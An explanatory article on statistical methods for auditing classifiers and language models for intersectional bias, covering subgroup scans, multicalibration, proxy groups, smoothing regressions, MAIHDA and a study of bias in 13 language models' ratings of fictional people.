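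A subgroup can include several values of each attribute, such as defendants who are Black or Hispanic and under 25. Four attributes with five values each give (2⁵ − 1)⁴, or about 920,000, possible subgroups. The scan avoids scoring them all by working on one attribute at a time. For a fixed q, each person adds a fixed amount to the score, so the score is highest when the subgroup includes every value of the attribute whose members add a positive amount in total. That set of values changes only at a few values of q. For an attribute with six values, the scan scores at most 11 sets instead of 63. It then moves to the next attribute and continues until the score stops rising. This can end at a subgroup that doesn't have the highest score overall, so the scan restarts from many random subgroups.

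To judge significance, the auditor generates artificial outcomes from the classifier's predictions, repeats the entire search on each artificial dataset, and compares the highest score from the real data with the highest scores from the artificial ones. Repeating the search each time corrects for the number of subgroups considered.

In the invented population, sex and race define nine possible subgroups: the four cells, the four single-attribute groups and everyone. Black women have the highest score for underestimates, 3.6, reached when their predicted odds are multiplied by 1.7. This score is just significant at the 5% level. The product term improved the log-likelihood by 9.1 because it accounts for the errors in all four cells. An auditor who can name the right interaction in advance therefore has a much more sensitive test.

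The scan finds where the classifier is wrong, which may not be where the data were distorted. If the true rate is 20% in every cell, the additive model overestimates risk most for Black women. But a scan for overestimates would return all Black people, who score 7.8, because Black women alone score only 6.7. The error for Black men is smaller, but there are twice as many of them, and a single factor fits both groups fairly well. This result describes the classifier correctly, but an auditor who used it to look for faulty records would check the records of 200 Black men unnecessarily.

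In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill compared the scan with a lasso regression that looked for patterns in the residuals using every two-, three- and four-way interaction. They used synthetic data with four attributes of six values each, added 1.5 to the log-odds of 100 records, and set both methods to raise false alarms 5% of the time. When they spread the bias over many related interactions, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. When they spread it over eight three-way interactions, the scan found 75% of the affected records on average and the lasso 35%.

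The lasso did better when all 100 records belonged to a single two-way or three-way interaction. A disparity that affects only Black women is a two-way interaction, so the comparison does not favour Bias Scan for the standard example of intersectional bias. Bias Scan's advantage is that it pools weak signals, for instance when a disparity affects young women in several racial groups.

Zhang and Neill also applied the scan to 6,172 COMPAS records, after converting the scores into probabilities with a logistic regression. The scores underestimated the risk of reoffending for defendants with more than five earlier offences (60% predicted, 72% actual) and overestimated it for those with none. After Zhang and Neill added earlier offences to the model, the scan found two more subgroups with biased predictions. The model underestimated risk for men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% actual) and overestimated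 it for women charged with misdemeanours who had scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 (38% predicted, 21% actual). Zhang and Neill found no significant bias by race.

That set of scores has no obvious explanation, and the subgroup contained only 202 people, so the search probably fitted some noise when choosing its boundaries. In tests on several datasets, Zhang and Neill found that the errors in detected subgroups usually had the same direction in held-out records, but were smaller. An auditor should therefore estimate an error's size from data not used to find the subgroup.

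### Comparing a subgroup with its counterpart

Bias Scan asks whether predictions match outcomes within a subgroup. Conditional Bias Scan, which Boxer, McFowland and Neill introduced in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, compares a subgroup of a protected class with the same subgroup outside it, such as Black women with women who are not Black. It has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a definition of fairness, which determines what to compare and what to hold equal. One option compares outcome rates among people with equal predictions. Another compares predictions or decisions among people with the same outcome.
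2. A model trained on people outside the protected class estimates what would be expected for each member of the class if there were no bias. People who resemble the class in their other characteristics get more weight in this model.
3. The scan searches for the subgroup of the class whose actual values depart most from the expected ones, using the same attribute-by-attribute procedure as Bias Scan.
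4. The auditor shuffles the labels for membership of the protected class, repeats the search many times and checks whether the original score is unusually high.

The researchers tested Conditional Bias Scan on 100 partly synthetic datasets, which combined the real characteristics of the COMPAS defendants with artificial outcomes and predictions. In each dataset, they randomly chose a protected class and a subgroup of it, then either raised the subgroup's predicted log-odds or lowered its true log-odds. They measured how much each method's returned subgroup overlapped with the chosen one. All four main versions of Conditional Bias Scan located the subgroup more accurately than GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost.

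The design of the other two auditing methods may account for much of this. In these tests, GerryFair used linear regressions to look for errors and Multiaccuracy Boost used ridge regression, both without product terms, so they could single out a combination of attributes only indirectly. The comparison also suited Conditional Bias Scan, because the simulated log-odds outside the protected class were additive apart from random variation between people, which is close to what its logistic regressions assume. The paper also notes that the other two methods are mainly for correcting classifiers, so they were not necessarily designed to locate a subgroup precisely.

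In the real COMPAS data, the largest racial disparity in false positive rates was among men. Among men who were not arrested again, the rate was 44% for Black defendants and 19% for others, compared with 42% and 20% when the sexes were combined. Scans that compared outcome rates among people with similar scores found no significant bias against Black defendants, but they did find that men aged 25 or over with at most five earlier offences were arrested again less often than younger men with similar records and scores. Scans that compare outcomes at similar scores are the relevant ones for detecting a misfit, because differences in outcome rates alone can produce differences in false positive rates. The 2026 published version also reports significant intersectional biases in a model trained on German credit data.

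The second step can introduce the same fault the auditor is looking for. The researchers estimated the expected values with logistic regression and warn that the results are reliable only if the models are well specified. For example, young women outside the protected class might have an unusually low outcome rate. If the regression has no term for young women, its expected value for young women in the class will be too high, and the scan may report a bias that comes from the auditor's own model.

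The comparison group may also contain nobody with a similar prediction. In the invented population, the additive classifier gives Black women a prediction of 36.8% and no white person a prediction above 24.4%. The regression would have to extrapolate to estimate how often white people with a prediction of 36.8% have the outcome. The researchers suggest checking the expected values and, where necessary, using methods that remain accurate if one of the two models in the second step is wrong.

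### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration, introduced earlier, set conditions that a classifier must satisfy across a whole collection of groups. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, give definitions that are easy to compare. Let f be the prediction, y the outcome, and g a function that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A classifier is multiaccurate if, for every group in the collection,

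|average of g × (f − y)| ≤ α

where α is the permitted error and the average covers the whole population. For multicalibration, the auditor calculates the same average separately among people with each predicted value, ignores its sign, and then averages over the predicted values. Errors at different predicted values can no longer cancel out, so multicalibration is the stricter condition.

In the invented population, the additive classifier's multiaccuracy error for women is zero, but its multicalibration error is 0.026, because Black and white women have different predicted values. With more inputs, those values would overlap, and the auditor would need to include Black women in the collection as a separate group.

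A short calculation shows which collections are adequate. Let h be any function of sex and race that an auditor might use to look for errors. Because the residual totals are +13.2, −13.2, −13.2 and +13.2 people out of 1,000, the average of h × (y − f) is

0.0132 × [h(Black women) − h(Black men) − h(white women) + h(white men)]

The expression in brackets is the interaction contrast of h. It is zero if h is a sum of one term for sex and one for race, so an additive audit finds nothing, and h must contain an interaction to detect the one that the classifier lacks. If h is 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else, the result is 0.0132. Among functions with values between −1 and 1, the most sensitive is +1 for Black women and white men and −1 for the other two groups, which gives 0.053.

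An audit can check for intersectional bias by testing every combination of up to a chosen number of characteristics. Kim and colleagues give the example of combinations of four, which cover race and gender together with two other characteristics. An auditor can also train a learning algorithm to predict the residuals and check its predictions on new data. Kim and colleagues used both decision trees and ridge regression for this. Ridge regression needs a product term to capture an interaction between characteristics, unless the data already encode the combination.

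The permitted error, α, must also be set carefully, because both definitions weight a group's error by its size. With α set at 0.02, the additive classifier would pass even if the collection included Black women. Guaranteeing an average error below five points for Black women requires an α below 0.005. Estimating such a small quantity reliably takes a large sample.

### Audits without race or sex labels

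All these methods require data on who belongs to which subgroup, except those that search for errors using other characteristics. Organisations often lack this data, and privacy rules may prevent an auditor from obtaining it. The usual substitute is a proxy, a guess at membership based on other recorded facts.

The proxy described earlier marks 60% of Black women and 10% of everyone else, so only 60 of the 150 people it marks in the invented population are Black women. If the proxy is unrelated to the outcome within each cell, the additive classifier underestimates the marked group's outcome rate by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 13.2 for Black women. With only 150 people, a gap of 4.4 points is well within the range of chance, so the auditor would probably miss the misfit.

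Bharti and colleagues show how to limit the true error from above when the auditor knows how often the proxy is wrong. Let e be the share of the population that the proxy misclassifies, and m the classifier's mean squared error. For both multiaccuracy and multicalibration,

true group's error ≤ proxy group's error + the smaller of e and √(m × e)

The bound requires no assumption about whom the proxy misclassifies. If the bound is small enough, an organisation can be confident about a subgroup it cannot identify. Bharti and colleagues also found that correcting a classifier's errors across the proxy groups can substantially lower the bound.

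For small subgroups, the proxy has to be extremely accurate. The proxy above misclassifies 40 Black women and 90 other people, so e is 0.13. This gives a bound of about 0.14, which is too loose to limit the error for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. To guarantee an average error of at most five points for Black women, the proxy could misclassify no more than five of the 1,000 people, even if the classifier had no error for the group the proxy identified.

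## Regression models that auditors fit to subgroup results

An auditor can calculate a subgroup's outcome rate or error rate from that subgroup's records alone, but there are often too few records for a precise estimate. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, by Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), shows how quickly subgroups shrink in a set of census records. The smallest has 9,216 people when the records are split by gender, 963 when they are also split by nationality (US or other), and five when race is added. In the diabetes sample that Herlihy and colleagues used, nearly half of the 32 subgroups had fewer than 25 members. With 25 members, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

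Auditors often drop small subgroups or merge them into a category called "other", which can hide the people an intersectional audit is meant to find. They can instead fit a regression to the results, so that the estimate for Black women also draws on the records of white women and Black men. They then have to decide whether to include terms for combinations of attributes.

### Smoothing with an additive model

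An auditor who fits the same additive model to an additive classifier's training data reproduces the classifier's predictions. If the auditor then uses those predictions as smoothed estimates of the subgroups' true rates, the auditor will find no error in any subgroup.

Additive smoothing can also mislead an auditor when the classifier itself is flexible. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of the Black women who have the outcome and 10% of everyone else who has it. An additive least-squares regression fitted to these results gives the following false negative rates:

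| Subgroup | People with the outcome | Actual rate | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 50 | 40% | 31.9% |
| Black men | 40 | 10% | 20.1% |
| White women | 60 | 10% | 16.7% |
| White men | 80 | 10% | 4.9% |

The auditor would report that the classifier misses Black men twice as often as it really does. The error comes entirely from the auditor's model, and more data from the same population would not correct it.

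Herlihy and colleagues compared several methods, including model-based metrics, an earlier Bayesian smoothing method, which they fitted with terms for race, age and gender but none for their combinations. This method produced the narrowest confidence intervals, but they contained the true value less often than they should have. The missing terms may be part of the reason, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the method also models the classifier's scores first and derives the error rates from them.

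### Allowing subgroups to depart from the sum

Foulds and colleagues propose a hierarchical logistic regression. It assumes that each subgroup's log-odds follow a normal distribution centred on an additive prediction, and it estimates the width of that distribution from the data. The more records a subgroup has, the further its estimate can move from the additive prediction.

One study tested how well several models predicted subgroup rates in held-out census and COMPAS records. For each dataset, the models predicted either the actual outcomes or a classifier's decisions, using all the available training records or a tenth of them, for a total of eight comparisons. A hierarchical model beat the raw subgroup rates in all eight, but a Bayesian logistic regression with no interaction terms scored slightly better than the hierarchical model in seven.

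That result is weaker support for additive smoothing than it seems. The score is an average over all subgroups, so a large error in one has a limited effect on it. In the census data, the models had to predict the decisions of a classifier that was itself a logistic regression, which probably favoured the additive model.

Foulds and colleagues also estimated how unequal the subgroups were, using only 1% of the records. Their measure, ε, is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' probabilities of the same result. In the census data, estimates from raw rates were off by an average of 2.1, so the ratio was wrong by a factor of about eight. The error was 0.57 for the additive Bayesian model (a factor of about 1.8) and 0.34 for the hierarchical one (about 1.4). In the COMPAS data, the additive model had the smaller error, 0.21 against 0.39 for the hierarchical model.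 The reference value in each case was the median estimate of all the models on full-sized samples, so these errors measure distance from that median rather than from a known true value.

Herlihy and colleagues use a lasso regression that always includes a term for every subgroup. For the diabetes data, it has 32 subgroup terms, ten for the separate values of race, age and gender, and seven for clinical and outcome information. With no penalty, the regression returns the raw subgroup results, and with a very heavy one it returns the same value for everyone. Herlihy and colleagues choose a penalty weight between these extremes by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest. The penalty can still suppress a small subgroup's term, as it can in a classifier. But because the model can represent any set of subgroup results, they expect its estimates to approach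 the true values as every subgroup grows.

To measure accuracy, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. They estimated six measures for each subgroup, including the selection rate and the false negative rate. Their regression estimates were considerably more accurate than the raw results, especially for subgroups with at most 25 members. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than those for the raw results and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

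Two older methods, the James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes, were about as accurate. Both pull every subgroup's result towards a single overall average and ignore which subgroups share a sex or a race. Most of the improvement in these data therefore seems to have come from reducing noise in the estimates rather than from modelling the attributes.

### Testing whether the combinations matter

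Herlihy and colleagues found the lasso's coefficients too variable to interpret. To test for interactions, they instead fit ordinary regressions with and without interaction terms and applied an F-test, which checks whether the extra terms reduce the squared error by more than chance would.

The test was tried on four artificial versions of the diabetes results. In one, white patients aged 40 to 59 had a lower rate than everyone else, and the test correctly found an interaction between age and race (p = 0.002). It also correctly found no significant interaction when only age mattered (p = 0.576) or when age and race had purely additive effects (p = 0.089). In the fourth version, only the patients' average number of diagnoses mattered, but the test still found an interaction (p < 0.001). A p-value that small is unlikely to be due to chance, so one of the test's assumptions probably failed.

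One analysis of speech recognition shows how an audit can go wrong by counting each recording from the same speaker as separate evidence. It compared word error rates for five commercial systems on 4,282 recordings. The rates were highest for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Tests that treated the recordings as independent supported an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and a system that mistranscribes a speaker once is likely to do so again. When the results were averaged for each speaker, an additive model was sufficient. The paper concludes that the data support additive disparities but cannot settle whether there is also an interaction. With an average of 26 speakers per subgroup, a modest interaction would be hard to detect.

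### MAIHDA

Social epidemiologists often use a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA. It adds a residual for each subgroup to an additive model:

outcome = additive prediction + subgroup residual + individual residual

The model assumes that the subgroup residuals are normally distributed around zero and estimates their variance. Foulds and colleagues propose a model with almost the same structure.

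Researchers usually fit two versions of the multilevel model. The first has no attribute terms and measures how much of the variation between people lies between subgroups. The second adds the attributes' main effects, and the resulting drop in variance between subgroups shows how much of the inequality between them is additive. *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the reading scores of 5,451 German students in 40 subgroups defined by gender, immigrant status, parental education and parental occupation. About 16% of the variation lay between subgroups, and additive effects accounted for 91% of that. Only one subgroup departed significantly from the additive prediction.

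The second model's estimate for a subgroup is a weighted average of the subgroup's own mean and its additive prediction. The weight on its own mean is

R = V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance of the subgroup residuals, W is the variance between individuals within subgroups, and n is the subgroup's size. One of the German subgroups contained 14 boys from non-immigrant families whose parents had little education but high-status jobs. Their average score was 463 and the additive prediction was 505. R was only 0.18, so the final estimate was 497. An auditor reading that figure would see little sign that these boys had scored 42 points below the additive prediction.

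Leckie and colleagues defend this adjustment because such a small sample can easily produce an extreme average. They show mathematically that MAIHDA's estimates are generally closer to the truth than raw averages, particularly when subgroups are small and inequality is mostly additive. In one example, a subgroup has ten members, 15% of the variation lies between subgroups, and 90% of that is additive. Across repeated samples, the variance of MAIHDA's estimate is about 2% of the variance of the raw average.

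The proof assumes that the second model correctly describes the population, including the normal distribution of subgroup residuals. In the ten-person example, the formulas imply that the raw average becomes more accurate than the model's estimate once the subgroup's true departure from additivity exceeds about 0.34 standard deviations of the outcome. That is nearly three times the typical departure, so under a normal distribution, departures that large would occur in fewer than one subgroup in 100. A disparity confined to one subgroup does not fit that distribution, because one departure is large and the rest are small.

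To see the effect, suppose five yes-or-no attributes define 32 subgroups of equal size, and the outcome rate is 50% in one subgroup and 20% in the other 31. Applying the formula for R to these rates gives the following average estimates for the affected subgroup:

| People per subgroup | Weight on the subgroup's own rate | MAIHDA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 41% |
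| 400 | 0.87 | 47% |

The additive prediction alone would be 25.6%. With 25 people per subgroup, MAIHDA's estimate for the one subgroup with a disparity is about 17 points too low on average, whereas the raw rate has a typical random error of ten points. For the other 31 subgroups, MAIHDA's typical error is roughly half that of the raw rate. An auditor could therefore choose the method that is more accurate overall and get a worse estimate for the subgroup with the disparity. MAIHDA's underestimate does shrink as data accumulate, unlike that of additive smoothing. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) warn in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* that the method handles small subgroups better than some alternatives but does not remove the problem of small samples.

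### Which average the main effects describe

Researchers commonly interpret MAIHDA's subgroup residuals as interactions. Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) objected to this in *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*, and Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020) replied in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*. They disagree about which population the main effects refer to.

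Both sides used the same simulation of 100,000 people in 32 subgroups, again defined by five yes-or-no attributes. Each of the first two attributes applies to 70% of the people, and each of the other three applies to half. Each attribute raises the outcome by 1, and having both of the first two raises it by a further 1. Without a term for that interaction, an ordinary regression gave the first attribute a coefficient of 1.7, and MAIHDA gave it 1.5.

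The formulas for absorption explain both numbers. An ordinary regression adds the interaction multiplied by the share of people who have the second attribute, which gives 1 + 0.7. In this simulation MAIHDA in effect gives every subgroup the same weight, so the share becomes one half and the coefficient is 1 + 0.5. The subgroups' departures from the additive prediction differ as well:

| People with | Share of population | Departure, ordinary regression | Departure, MAIHDA |
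|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the first two attributes | 49% | +0.09 | +0.25 |
| Only one of them | 42% | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Neither | 9% | +0.49 | +0.25 |

Lizotte and colleagues argued that MAIHDA's main effects describe an artificial population in which all subgroups are equally large, so departures from them do not meaningfully measure interaction. They preferred ordinary regression, with a penalty term when some subgroups are small.

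Evans and colleagues answered that MAIHDA weights subgroups by how precisely the data measure them. The weights are equal only when subgroups are large or very different. In the simulation, about 67% of the variation was between subgroups, compared with less than 5% in most real applications. With less data or smaller differences, MAIHDA's main effects move towards those of an ordinary regression. They also argued that weighting by population makes the majority's experience the standard for what is average.

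When MAIHDA was modified to keep the ordinary regression's main effects, its subgroup residuals had a correlation of 0.87 with the usual MAIHDA residuals in the simulation, and of 0.98 in body mass index data from 32,788 Americans. On this evidence, the objection is valid in principle but seldom changes the results much.

The dispute is about which reference population to use, a choice that Lengerich and colleagues also found necessary for purified interactions, so more data would not settle it. Both sides accept MAIHDA's estimates of the subgroup averages. The interaction contrast is 1 in both columns of the table (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.49 and 4 × 0.25). Auditors can avoid the problem by reporting subgroup averages and contrasts. If they rank subgroups by residual, they should say how the model weighted each subgroup, because people with neither attribute have the largest residual in the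 ordinary regression.

### Worse than each attribute alone

Many audits of language models use no regression and rely on the criterion described earlier, that a combination of identities fares worse than each identity does separately. Additive effects can satisfy this criterion, and Rahul and colleagues work out how often they do.

The audit asks a language model to rate fictional people on many questions, so each group has a profile of average answers. The criterion compares distances from the overall average profile. Suppose two attributes each move the profile by three points and do not interact. If they affect unrelated questions, the combination is 4.2 points from the average and meets the criterion. If they move the profile in the same direction, the combination is six points away. The criterion fails only if the two effects largely oppose each other, at an angle of 120 degrees or more.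 At 150 degrees, the combination is 1.6 points from the average, and the criterion could miss a real interaction of moderate size.

The significance tests in these audits do not fix the problem. A typical test shuffles the identity labels among the fictional people many times and checks whether the original result is more extreme than most of the shuffled results. Shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any interaction, so a significant result shows only that identity matters in some way.

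Rahul and colleagues replace both the criterion and the test:

1. They fit a least-squares regression with a coefficient for every value of every attribute, but no combination terms. Including all the attributes prevents mistakes such as blaming an interaction when a subgroup happens to contain more poor people than usual.
2. They average the residuals of each subgroup's members and measure how far this average profile is from zero.
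3. They create 2,000 artificial datasets by keeping each person's fitted answers and randomly reversing the signs of that person's residuals. This preserves the separate effects but cancels any interaction.
4. They adjust the distances for subgroup size. A subgroup is flagged if its adjusted distance exceeds the highest one for any subgroup in 95% of the artificial datasets.

The regression in the first step deliberately omits interactions so that the auditor can look for them in the residuals. Its main effects still absorb part of any interaction, so the residuals don't measure the interaction's full size.

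### Results on data with known interactions

To compare the methods, Rahul and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets from the real answers of three language models. Each dataset kept the attributes' separate effects but contained no interactions, so any of the 738 subgroups that a method flagged was a false positive. The researchers then added interactions of known size to measure how many each method found.

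| Criterion | Artificial data for the test | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each attribute alone | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% |
| Worse than each attribute alone | Separate effects kept | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the additive prediction | Separate effects kept | 0.09 | 84% |

The usual criterion with shuffled labels produced at least one false flag in every dataset, and only about 6% of its flags were correct when interactions were present. Keeping the separate effects in the artificial data eliminated nearly all the false flags, but the criterion then missed two thirds of the interactions. When a small interaction pushed a subgroup further in the direction its attributes already moved it, this version found slightly more interactions than the new method (43% against 38%). When an equally small interaction was at right angles to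 that direction, it found none, while the new method found 53%.

The 84% figure probably overstates how well the new method detects interactions. The planted interactions copied a pattern that the method had found in real answers, and Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. A separate regression for each question, with standard errors that allow for unequal variability, found 76% of the same interactions with a similar false-alarm rate. When the whole interaction was in a single question, the separate regressions found 97% of interactions and the new method found 53%, though about half of the regressions' flags were false.

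### Rounded answers

Those datasets contained continuous values, but real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create interactions. Suppose the underlying score is 3.3 and each of two attributes adds 0.15. With one attribute the score is 3.45, which still rounds to 3. With both it is 3.6, which rounds to 4, so the attributes change the answer only when they occur together.

When Rahul and colleagues rounded the synthetic answers, false alarms became more common for all the published methods and for their own:

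| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the additive prediction | 20% | 72% |
| PERMANOVA, which tests a whole pair of attributes | 73% | 2% |
| MAIHDA | 97% | 28% |
| Regression for each question, robust standard errors | 99% | 20% |
| Worse than each attribute alone, shuffled labels | 100% | 18% |

The second column comes from datasets with no planted interactions, and the third from datasets with large ones. MAIHDA and PERMANOVA are slow to run, so their results come from only 30 datasets. MAIHDA's result also partly reflects the number of tests, because its usual intervals don't correct for testing 738 subgroups at once.

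The 20% figure excludes flags in subgroups where rounding alone had produced an interaction large enough to detect. If those flags count as false, the figure is 40%. Rahul and colleagues report both and note that 40% is the official result if their registered plan is read literally. In a further check, they kept the irregularities of rounded answers but made the expected answers exactly additive. False flags appeared in only 4.7% of those 2,600 datasets. The extra flags therefore came from interactions that exist on the answer scale but not in the underlying scores, which is another case where the result depends on the scale. Rahul and colleagues recommend confirming any single flagged subgroup with a model designed for ordered categories.

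### An audit of 13 language models

Rahul and colleagues then applied the test to 13 open language models with up to 24 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste. Each person appears in a short everyday scene, such as waiting for a ferry. The models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression, and the researchers combined the ratings into nine scale scores.

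On the scale scores, the test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups (3.0%), while the usual criterion with shuffled labels flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine subgroups per model were flagged by both. When the researchers analysed the individual questions instead, their test flagged 7.5%.

Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2% of the subgroups tested but received a third of the flags. All 13 models showed an interaction for transgender people described as queer and for those described as heterosexual, and 12 showed one for queer men. Some of these results depend on each other, because a strong interaction in one subgroup leaves residuals in others that share an attribute. After the researchers added a term for queer transgender people, the interaction for queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models.

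The effects were small on any one scale. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model scored queer transgender people 0.28 points lower than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. This reduction weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. In a new sample of 5,000 fictional people, only about half of the flagged subgroups were flagged again, but nearly all the main gender and orientation results recurred.

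The test also missed an interaction between caste and economic status because it had too little data. It flagged no subgroup involving caste in more than four models, and 47 combinations of caste and economic status had fewer than 50 people, too few to test. The researchers therefore took individual descriptions and changed two labels, first separately and then together. In 12 of the 13 models, changing Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor working class produced a larger interaction than a reference pair of minor changes in age and class. The interaction was about as large as the one from changing man to transgender person and heterosexual to queer.

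These models can represent interactions, unlike an additive classifier, whose log-odds never show one. The 3.0% therefore reflects how the models answered. In most of the subgroups tested, the test found no clear departure from the sum of the separate effects. But the fictional people have no true anxiety scores, so the audit cannot show whether the models are right to treat most combinations additively or have failed to learn interactions that exist among real people. Rahul and colleagues suggest giving the same questionnaires to people and comparing their answers with the models'.
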